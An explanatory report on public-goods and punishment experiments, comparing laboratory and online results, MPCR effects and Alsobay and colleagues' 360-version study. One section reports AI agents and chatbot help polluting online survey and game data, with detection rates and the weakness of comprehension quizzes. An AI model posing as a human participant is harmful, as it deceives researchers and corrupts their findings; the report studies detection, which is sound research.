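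These savings are much smaller in live group games. In Rigotti and colleagues' experiment, a laboratory student cost seven times as much as an MTurk worker, but when Arechar and colleagues ran the punishment game, a usable laboratory group cost only 1.7 times as much as an online one. Arechar and colleagues had to pay for groups that lost a member, while Rigotti and colleagues could use each person's answers separately.

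### Doubling the return on contributions

Even if students respond more to incentives than online participants do in two-player dilemmas, they may not in public-goods games. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023), in *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments*, had 716 people each make a single contribution in a group of four, with an MPCR of either 0.4 or 0.8. The participants were University of Innsbruck students, who took part in the laboratory or online, and British people on Prolific.

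Doubling the MPCR makes contributing much more attractive, because the contributor loses 0.2 points instead of 0.6 for each point contributed, and the others gain twice as much. It also raises what everyone can earn, so some people with the higher MPCR started with half as many points, which kept the earnings from full cooperation the same. The figures below show average contributions as a percentage of the points people started with.

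| | MPCR 0.4 | MPCR 0.8 | MPCR 0.8, half the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, laboratory | 45.2 | 41.0 | 48.2 |
| Students, online | 41.9 | 42.4 | 50.4 |
| Prolific | 39.6 | 41.6 | 42.3 |

None of the three samples responded significantly to increased benefits. Across all three, *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, the journal version, reports that contributions changed by −0.7 percentage points when people kept their full endowment (95 percent range −6.4 to 5.0). In earlier experiments with repeated rounds, contributions rose by 17 to 30 percentage points as early as the first round. When people in the online study had half the points, contributions rose by 4.7 percentage points, and the range extends to 10.3, so a modest response remains possible.

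The researchers doubt that inattention explains this. Contributions were not spread evenly between 0 and 100, as they would be if people had chosen at random, and those who expected more from others gave more. This rules out a sample in which everyone clicked at random, but not one in which a quarter did. Careless people who typed the same number as both their expectation and their contribution would even strengthen the link between the two. Stronger evidence is that everyone had to type in the correct MPCR before continuing, and that students in a laboratory didn't respond either.

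People also didn't expect others to contribute more when the MPCR was 0.8. A conditional cooperator whose expectations stay the same has no reason to contribute more, even if contributing costs less.

MTurk workers, however, have responded strongly to the MPCR. In *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* (van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues, 2020), 648 workers played ten rounds in groups of three, with new partners every round. Each worker played with one of 12 MPCRs, from 0.37 to 0.83. In the first round, workers with the lowest MPCR contributed 38 percent of their points and those with the highest contributed 68 percent. In the last round, they contributed 17 and 61 percent.

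At most about a third of the workers with the lowest MPCR can have been clicking at random in the last round. Random contributions average 50 percent, so a larger share would have raised the average above the observed 17 percent even if everyone else had given nothing.

Van den Berg and colleagues tested many MPCRs and found that contributions rose steeply up to an MPCR of about 0.55 and hardly at all beyond 0.7, leveling off at around 63 percent. A comparison of 0.7 with 0.8 should therefore show almost no difference, even among attentive people. The leveling off can't explain the Innsbruck result, because the range from 0.4 to 0.8 includes most of the steep rise.

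A more likely reason is that the MTurk workers knew they would play ten rounds and had played two practice rounds before their first real decision. Struwe and colleagues suggest that people in repeated games contribute partly to encourage later cooperation, which a higher MPCR makes more worthwhile. Changing partners every round weakens that motive but may not eliminate it.

Thinking about other people's reactions may be enough to make online participants respond to the MPCR. Struwe and colleagues cite an experiment by Gächter and Fages on Prolific, in which people filled in contribution tables for both MPCRs and then made one real contribution. Those with the higher MPCR contributed more. The single contribution was the same task as in Innsbruck, so people on Prolific can evidently respond to the MPCR after some preparation.

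The MTurk results are harder to reconcile. Workers responded clearly to the MPCR in one experiment and not at all to the temptation to defect in the other. The change in payoffs was larger in the public-goods game, where workers also saw what others did. The workers in that game may also have been better participants. Rigotti and colleagues cite research suggesting that the quality of MTurk data fell shortly before the pandemic.

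### The platforms in 2025 and 2026

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports replications of 26 MTurk experiments published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018. Of the 26, 54 percent replicated, and the new effects averaged 45 percent of the original size. Earlier projects that repeated laboratory experiments had similar results, so unreliable findings are not unique to MTurk. The researchers chose 24 of the 26 experiments because social scientists in a decision market had rated them most or least likely to replicate, so 54 percent may not be the rate for MTurk experiments in general.

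More recent evidence about MTurk is discouraging. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for automation. They detected automated respondents in 11 to 16 percent of cases on MTurk and at most 1 percent on every other platform. Gordon, who works for Prolific, calls MTurk "the wild west of online sampling" in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). That article attributes the automated MTurk responses to chatbots, but the paper's abstract says they looked more like traditional bots.

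Gordon and colleagues found that differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more than AI. Poor human responses and AI responses are easy to confuse. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that less than 3 percent of the responses in their sample came from humans. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, later papers attributed most poor responses to people.

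Other estimates of the share of AI agents among online participants are much higher. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used tests designed to detect agents on seven platforms. Between 6 and 41 percent of online participants failed, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. Some of the online failures may have been careless humans, since people may concentrate better in person than at home.

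*A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* documents irregularities on Prolific and argues that researchers have little ability to verify who takes part. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of unusual response times. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that such response times don't imply bots. Van der Stigchel's group accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but still considers online experiments vulnerable.

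The best evidence on how often online participants get help from a chatbot comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to the 712,930 submissions they had made since December 2022, in more than 127,000 studies. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 percent of the submissions. Although 68 percent of the workers had used it at least once, 21 people accounted for 64 percent of the cases.

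This helps to explain much more alarming figures. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which about a third of Prolific respondents had used AI to answer open-ended questions. A third of people could have done this at some point even if AI affects very few of their answers. The 1 percent figure may be somewhat too low, since three quarters of the 408 workers also used other AI services, which Sehgal and colleagues could not observe. But they studied only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, which may have raised the figure.

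Past rates may not last. CloudResearch's Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that the company has now caught fully autonomous agents attempting surveys. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that agents can complete a survey at little or no cost, and that no single check reliably catches all of them. Written answers distinguished agents from humans best.

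### What can spoil a live group game

AI-written text is mainly a problem for surveys. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, considers text-heavy tasks the most vulnerable and supervised or identity-checked sessions less vulnerable. In most public-goods games, participants enter numbers, so there is little text for AI to write, but experimenters also can't use written answers to spot an AI agent unless they add an open question.

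Chatbots can still help people get into a game they don't understand. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved factual knowledge, reading comprehension or reasoning, which are what a comprehension quiz tests. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede Game* (2026) calls such a quiz a major barrier to bots, but acknowledges that it is much harder to detect someone consulting a chatbot on a second device. Today's AI models can easily do the arithmetic in these quizzes, so passing one is no longer good evidence that a participant understands the game or is human.

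A single agent also does more damage in a live group than in a survey. If 1 percent of survey respondents are agents, they can change an average on a 20-point scale by at most 0.2 points. But if 1 percent of players are agents, about 4 percent of groups of four and 18 percent of groups of twenty will contain at least one. At the rates Gordon and colleagues found on MTurk, 37 to 50 percent of groups of four would contain at least one. Many simple bots would probably fail the quiz or run out of time, though, and be counted as dropouts.

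An undetected agent that contributes nothing would probably lower its human partners' contributions, just as a human free rider would. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), 236 people on Prolific played a cooperation game in groups that included bots. How much they cooperated depended on what the group did, not on whether the label was "human" or "AI."

So far, few experimenters seem to have caught automated agents in live games on Prolific. *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) paired people in an auction in February and March 2026 and excluded only one participant for automated responding. The 1,395 participants it kept could include agents that nobody noticed.

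In a survey, someone with two accounts is counted twice, but in a public-goods game duplicate accounts also change the incentives. In a group of four with an MPCR of 0.4, a person controlling two of the players gets back 0.8 points for each point contributed instead of 0.4. For a person controlling three, the return is 1.2, so contributing everything earns that person the most, and the experimenter would mistake this self-interest for generosity by three people. Random grouping makes this unlikely in a large session, but if the software forms groups by order of arrival, accounts that one person logs in to at the same time could easily end up in the same group.

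Seeing participants on video makes agents and duplicates much easier to detect, but it eliminates most of the savings from online research. Rigotti and colleagues spent $21.75 on each student they supervised over Zoom, only 33 cents less than on each student in the laboratory.

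## Punishment in 360 versions of the game played online

Alsobay and colleagues recruited almost everyone from Prolific and varied the game, whereas researchers who test whether a laboratory result holds online usually keep the game the same and change who plays it or where. Across 360 versions, punishment raised contributions on average but lowered earnings, and its effect on earnings differed between versions. A laboratory experiment and an online one can therefore produce different results about punishment simply because they used different games.

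*Science* published the work in April 2026, with "affects" instead of "impacts" in the title, according to MIT Sloan's press release *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). The press release describes the same 360 conditions and the same two leading features as the 2025 version of the work, which contains the detailed figures.

### Fourteen features, two waves

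Every player received 20 points per round in all versions. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 other features.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Length | 1 to 30 rounds |
| MPCR | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Possible contributions | Any amount, or all or nothing |
| Framing | Points start with the player (opt-in) or in the pot (opt-out) |
| Chat between players | On or off |
| Others' earnings | Visible or hidden |
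| Who punished or rewarded whom | Visible or hidden |
| Number of rounds | Known or unknown |
| Rewards | On or off |
| Points given per point spent on a reward | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Punishment | On or off |
| Points removed per point spent on punishment | 1 to 4 |
| Smallest amount a player can spend on either | 1 to 4 points |

In the first wave, 3,618 people played 335 usable games in 320 versions. Alsobay and colleagues chose the versions with a Sobol sequence, a method that spreads them evenly over the possible combinations, and planned to run each version only once. A single game reveals little about its version because groups differ so much by chance. But for a fixed budget, running many versions once gives a better picture of how features combine than running a few versions repeatedly.

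In the second wave, Alsobay and colleagues tested fewer settings but measured each more precisely. They drew 20 new settings at random and posted them in advance, along with the planned number of games. Each setting had 8 to 12 usable games with punishment and 8 to 12 without it, for a total of 417 games with 3,482 people.

All participants in the second wave and most in the first came from Prolific. The other 604 were MTurk workers from a panel that the researchers had selected for attentiveness. The researchers switched to Prolific because too few panel members were available and the quality of other MTurk workers was poor.

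For each setting, the researchers ran the games with and without punishment in the same session and randomly assigned people to one or the other. This makes the comparison fair, except for any bias from later dropout.

### A common scale for different games

Earnings in points can't be compared across these versions, because full cooperation is worth far more in some than in others. Alsobay and colleagues therefore used normalized efficiency:

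normalized efficiency = (actual earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) ÷ (earnings if everybody contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

All three figures are totals for the group. In the four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4, a group earns 80 points per round if nobody contributes and 128 if everybody contributes everything. With three full contributors and one free rider, it earns 116, so its normalized efficiency is (116 − 80) ÷ (128 − 80), or 0.75. When nobody punishes or rewards, normalized efficiency always equals the share of their points that the players contributed.

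If one contributor then spends 4 points to take 12 from the free rider, the group has 100 points left and scores 0.42. A group that contributes nothing and still punishes scores below zero.

Rewards can push efficiency above 1. In one first-wave game, 15 players agreed over chat to spend all their points rewarding one another in every round. They reached an efficiency of 27, and Alsobay and colleagues excluded the game as an outlier.

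A drawback of normalized efficiency is that the same act of punishment lowers it much more in some games than in others. In a two-person game with an MPCR of 0.55, full cooperation adds only 4 points per round to joint earnings. Spending one point to deduct three from the other player destroys 4 points, so it lowers that round's score by 1.0. In a group of 20 with an MPCR of 0.5, full cooperation adds 3,600 points, and the same deduction lowers the score by 0.001. A few small groups with little to gain from cooperating can therefore pull down the average a great deal.

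### More contributions, lower earnings

Here are the averages in both waves.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions without punishment | 73% | 74% |
| Contributions with punishment | 80% | 82% |
| Normalized efficiency without punishment | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Normalized efficiency with punishment | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Change in normalized efficiency (95% range) | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.00) |

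The rise in contributions is clear in both waves. The fall in efficiency is significant in the first wave (p = 0.005) but just short of significance in the second (p = 0.056).

Without the points lost to punishment, the extra contributions would have raised efficiency by about 0.07 in the first wave and 0.08 in the second. Efficiency fell instead, so the points lost by punishing and being punished must have lowered it by about 0.16 and 0.12, roughly 2.3 and 1.6 times what the extra contributions would have added. These figures are rough because players in many versions could also gain or lose points through rewards.

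The second-wave result is close to that of Arechar and colleagues' MTurk workers, whose earnings correspond to a fall from 0.63 to 0.58.

But contributions rose much less than in earlier experiments. Without punishment, players were 27 percentage points short of full contribution in the first wave and 26 in the second. Punishment closed 26 percent of this gap in the first wave and 31 percent in the second, compared with 62 percent among the MTurk workers and 68 percent in the laboratory at Harvard and Yale. So the high starting level doesn't fully explain the small increase. The mix of games may also have contributed, since it included single-round games, in which nobody can respond to punishment, and games with weak punishment.

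The threat of punishment alone can raise contributions, even in single-round games. In *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), people played a public-goods game once in groups of 4, 20 or 40. Punishment increased cooperation at every group size, although people in larger groups gained less from each point they contributed.

### How much did the effect vary?

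Alsobay and colleagues report that the effect of punishment on normalized efficiency ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent gain. The 43 percent gain, from 0.56 to 0.80, comes from the first wave, in which they ran most versions only once and so averaged the games within each of 20 clusters of similar versions. In the second wave, where each estimate comes from repeated games of a single setting, the largest gain was 29 percent (from 0.63 to 0.81) and the largest loss was again 44 percent (from 0.72 to 0.40).

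The effect probably varies less than even the second-wave range suggests. If researchers measured the same effect 20 times in small samples, the highest and lowest estimates would still be far apart.

Chance heavily influences the first-wave estimates. The largest estimated loss, 0.34 on the normalized scale, comes from only 13 games, and its 95 percent range runs from a loss of 0.78 to a gain of 0.10. Taken individually, only two of the 20 clusters have effects that differ significantly from zero, a gain of 0.25 and a loss of 0.24.

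To check whether the effects differed, Alsobay and colleagues used Cochran's Q, which compares the spread of the estimates with the spread expected from chance. With 20 estimates, chance alone produces a Q of about 19. Q was 29.0 in the first wave (p = 0.066) and 30.3 in the second (p = 0.048).

The first of these results depends on a single cluster, the one that gained 0.25. Without it, Q falls to about 14, below the 18 that chance alone would produce. However, another test that did not use the clusters also found differences in both waves (p < 0.01). Together, the two tests are good evidence that the effect of punishment on earnings depends on the game.

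The researchers estimate that real differences account for only about a third of the variation in the measured effects, and chance for the rest. If all the second-wave estimates were equally precise, the true effects would be spread about 60 percent as widely as the measured ones. Punishment would still help in some games and hurt in others, but its effects would range from roughly −0.2 to +0.1, rather than from −0.32 to +0.18.

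### Predicting games that nobody had played

If the differences in the first wave were due only to chance, they would not help predict results in the second. Alsobay and colleagues trained five statistical models on the 150 first-wave settings that had usable games both with and without punishment. They then used each model to predict the 20 new settings' results with punishment from their features and their results without punishment.

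For this test they used ordinary efficiency, which is a group's earnings divided by what it would earn under full cooperation. The four-player group that earned 116 out of a possible 128 points would have an efficiency of 91 percent.

The best model was an elastic net, a form of regression that reduces the weight of features that contribute little to its predictions. Its typical error was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points for always guessing the first-wave average. The model's squared error was 53 percent lower than that of the constant guess, which the researchers report as an out-of-sample R² of 0.53.

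People given the same information did little better than the constant guess. The average forecast of 53 academics had an R² of 0.02, and that of 500 people on Prolific, half of whom had played in the experiment, had an R² of 0.05. No individual forecaster beat the model, but the best one, a Prolific participant, came very close. Most of the academics did not specialize in these games. The researchers reached 71 people who had written public-goods papers, but only six took part.

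The R² of 0.53 is probably too favorable, because it is the highest of the five models' scores on the new settings. The elastic net achieved it, but in tests within the first wave, a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had both done slightly better. If Alsobay and colleagues had committed to one of those two in advance, the R² would have been 0.23 or 0.33, which is still better than the human forecasts.

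The comparison is also uncertain because it covers only 20 new settings. The 95 percent range for the model's advantage over the academics is −0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The researchers published all five sets of predictions before collecting the human forecasts, but they already had the game results when they did so. They acknowledge that they could have registered their method for choosing the models before running the second wave.

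### The features that mattered

To see which features the elastic net relied on, Alsobay and colleagues shuffled each feature's values among the 20 new settings and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling chat raised the error most, by 60 percent, followed by framing (18 percent), length (11.5 percent) and the availability of rewards (4.6 percent).

Groups did better with punishment when they could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that players used the chat to agree on how much everyone should contribute and whom to punish, which would reduce revenge and prevent several people from punishing the same free rider more than necessary.

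The figure of 60 percent may overstate how much chat changes the effect of punishment. Chat also helps groups cooperate when nobody can punish, and because the model predicted total efficiency, it had to separate the two influences. It could do this only by using the result without punishment, which was noisy because in the first wave it usually came from a single game. The model could therefore have counted some of chat's ordinary benefit as an increase in the benefit of punishment.

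Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat, and the benefit was smaller when they could see one another's earnings. Players who see free riders earning more may lose interest in enforcing the rules, though this is again a guess.

Framing the game so that players' points started in the common pot made punishment work better when players could contribute any amount, but worse when they had to contribute all or nothing. Alsobay and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Players can earn exactly the same amounts under either framing, so someone who cared only about money would ignore the difference.

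Chat was the most important feature in all five models, but the ranking of the other features varied. The finding about chat is therefore more reliable than that ranking.

The strength of punishment, meaning how many points a player can remove for each point spent, hardly affected the predictions. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the mechanics of punishment may matter less than the circumstances in which people use it, or that the model may have overfitted, learning accidental patterns about punishment strength in the first wave that did not hold in the second. In their discussion, they no longer mention overfitting and state that the cost and impact of punishment have "negligible effects."

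The result for cost is less surprising than it sounds, because "cost" here means the smallest amount a player can spend on punishment at once. When it rises from 1 to 3 points, players have to punish in larger amounts, but each point spent still removes just as much.

### Punishment strength in the laboratory

The strength of punishment made a large difference in an earlier laboratory experiment. In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikiforakis and Normann (2005; journal version 2008) had 120 people in London play ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with an MPCR of 0.4 and no chat. Each group played under one condition, with six groups playing without punishment and six at each of four strengths.

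The table adds normalized efficiency to their results, along with the average number of points that each player spent on punishment per round.

| Points removed per point spent | Average contribution | Points spent on punishment | Earnings | Normalized efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.69 | – | 22.81 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 8.05 | 1.25 | 22.33 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 11.83 | 1.07 | 23.90 | 0.33 |
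| 3 | 15.87 | 0.84 | 26.15 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 17.03 | 0.43 | 28.09 | 0.67 |

First-round contributions did not differ significantly between the conditions. Contributions then fell when a punishment point removed only 1, stayed roughly level when it removed 2, and rose when it removed 3 or 4. Players with the strongest punishment used it least, which is why they earned the most.

Egas and Riedl tested strength online and also found that it mattered. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) reanalyzes their data and calls the experiment a laboratory study, but Egas and Riedl ran it over the internet. Participants played six rounds in groups of three, with new partners each round. They contributed significantly more when paying 1 point removed 3 than when they paid 1 to remove 1, 3 to remove 1 or 3 to remove 3. Playing online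 is therefore unlikely to explain why Alsobay and colleagues found strength unimportant.

A difference as large as London's across all versions should have been obvious, but a difference of 5 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. In London, going from the weakest punishment to the strongest raised ordinary efficiency by 18 points, from 70 to 88 percent. When Alsobay and colleagues tested their models within the first wave, typical errors were about 13 points. With errors of that size and 150 settings, an ordinary regression would usually detect a difference of about 8 points between the weakest and strongest punishment.

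The most likely explanation is that the strength of punishment matters in games like the London one and much less in most of the others. The London players contributed less than a quarter of their points without punishment, so strong punishment had more room to raise contributions there than among Alsobay and colleagues' players, who contributed almost three quarters.

### Short games and long ones

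Researchers have usually seen the length of the game as the main condition for punishment to raise earnings, as in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*. The main evidence is *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008), in which groups of three played either 10 or 50 rounds with an MPCR of 0.5 and the one-for-three price. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that, among the 207 participants, punishment raised contributions by 3.6 points in the short game and 9.6 in the long one. Punishment lowered earnings by 4.7 points per round in the short game and raised them by about 3 in the long one.

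In the short game, the loss of 4.7 points from punishment was almost half of the 10 points per player per round that full cooperation added, although *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a statement from the University of Nottingham, describes the effect as "moderately harmful." As a fraction of those 10 points, the effect of punishment rose from −0.47 to +0.3 when only the length of the game changed. That difference is larger than the entire range across Alsobay and colleagues' second-wave settings.

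Even in the first ten rounds, players in the long game contributed more and punished less harshly than players who knew that their game would end after ten. The long game therefore did more than give groups time to recover an early loss. The prospect of many more rounds together seems to have made the threat of punishment more persuasive.

*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) found a similar benefit in games of 30 rounds, the longest that Alsobay and colleagues used. Students in Melbourne played in fixed groups of four, with ten groups in each condition. In the first 15 rounds, groups earned the same with and without punishment. In the last 15, players earned 27.69 points per round with punishment and 22.67 without it (p = 0.028). Over all 30 rounds, the difference was not significant (p = 0.15).

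The benefit disappeared when players could take revenge. In a third condition, they could see who had punished them and punish them in return immediately, for as many stages as they liked within the same round. Contributions were about as high as with ordinary punishment, but some players got into feuds. Even in the last 15 rounds, earnings were not significantly higher than without punishment.

Alsobay and colleagues also varied whether players could see who had punished them, and did not single this out as an important feature. But their players could punish only once per round, so anyone who wanted revenge had to wait until the next round. Feuds therefore had less opportunity to escalate than in Melbourne.

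Both laboratory experiments seem to contradict the finding that longer games increase the value of punishment only when players can chat. In Melbourne, punishment became more profitable over time without chat. The high contributions online may again explain the difference. Without punishment, Melbourne's groups contributed 29 percent of their points in the first half of the game and 22 percent in the second, so punishment had more room to raise contributions as the game went on. If online groups kept contributing most of their points even without punishment, additional rounds would add little to its value.

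Anyone could test this with the published data by comparing how contributions changed over the rounds in long games without punishment or chat. There may be too few such games to give a reliable answer, because only about a quarter of the first-wave versions can have had neither chat nor rewards, and those were spread over every length from 1 to 30 rounds.

### When two experiments disagree

Alsobay and colleagues' results suggest that the same people on Prolific could produce opposite findings about punishment in different versions of the game. Suppose a laboratory finds that punishment raises earnings in a 25-round game with chat, and another team finds that it lowers earnings in a 10-round online game without chat. The difference could come from the number of rounds and the chat, so it would not by itself show that online participants punish less sensibly than students.

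A replication can easily change the features that mattered most in their model without anyone paying much attention. An experimenter might leave out the chat because moderating it online is difficult, shorten the game to reduce dropout, or switch to all-or-nothing contributions because they are easier to explain. Each change might be reasonable, but the replication would no longer cleanly test whether the laboratory finding holds online.

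Two experiments can also disagree when the game is almost identical. The London groups with the one-for-three price played ten rounds in groups of four with an MPCR of 0.4, like Arechar and colleagues' laboratory participants at Harvard and Yale. Punishment raised earnings in London but lowered them in the laboratory at Harvard and Yale. The people may have differed, as they did across Herrmann and colleagues' 16 cities. The order of play may also have mattered, because the Londoners with punishment had not first played ten rounds without it. With only six groups per condition, chance could also have played a large part.

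Alsobay and colleagues can't show how much the participants matter compared with the game, because they deliberately kept the population much the same. Their Prolific participants lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, spoke fluent English and had completed more than 50 earlier studies. The researchers cite some evidence that the design of an experiment matters more than its population, but they say the interaction between the two is largely unexplored.

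The experiment also had no laboratory groups. Without punishment, contributions were 73 percent, far above those in London or Melbourne. The difference could be due to the chat, rewards and higher multipliers in many versions, to the people on Prolific, or to playing at home, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Researchers could test whether the features of the game matter in the same way in a laboratory by running a few of the 20 second-wave settings with students, choosing some in which punishment helped online and some in which it hurt. If punishment helped and hurt in the same settings as it did online, the features would matter in the same way, even if students contributed less overall. Each setting would need more than the 8 to 12 groups per condition that Alsobay and colleagues used, because their estimates for single settings were too noisy to be a precise benchmark.
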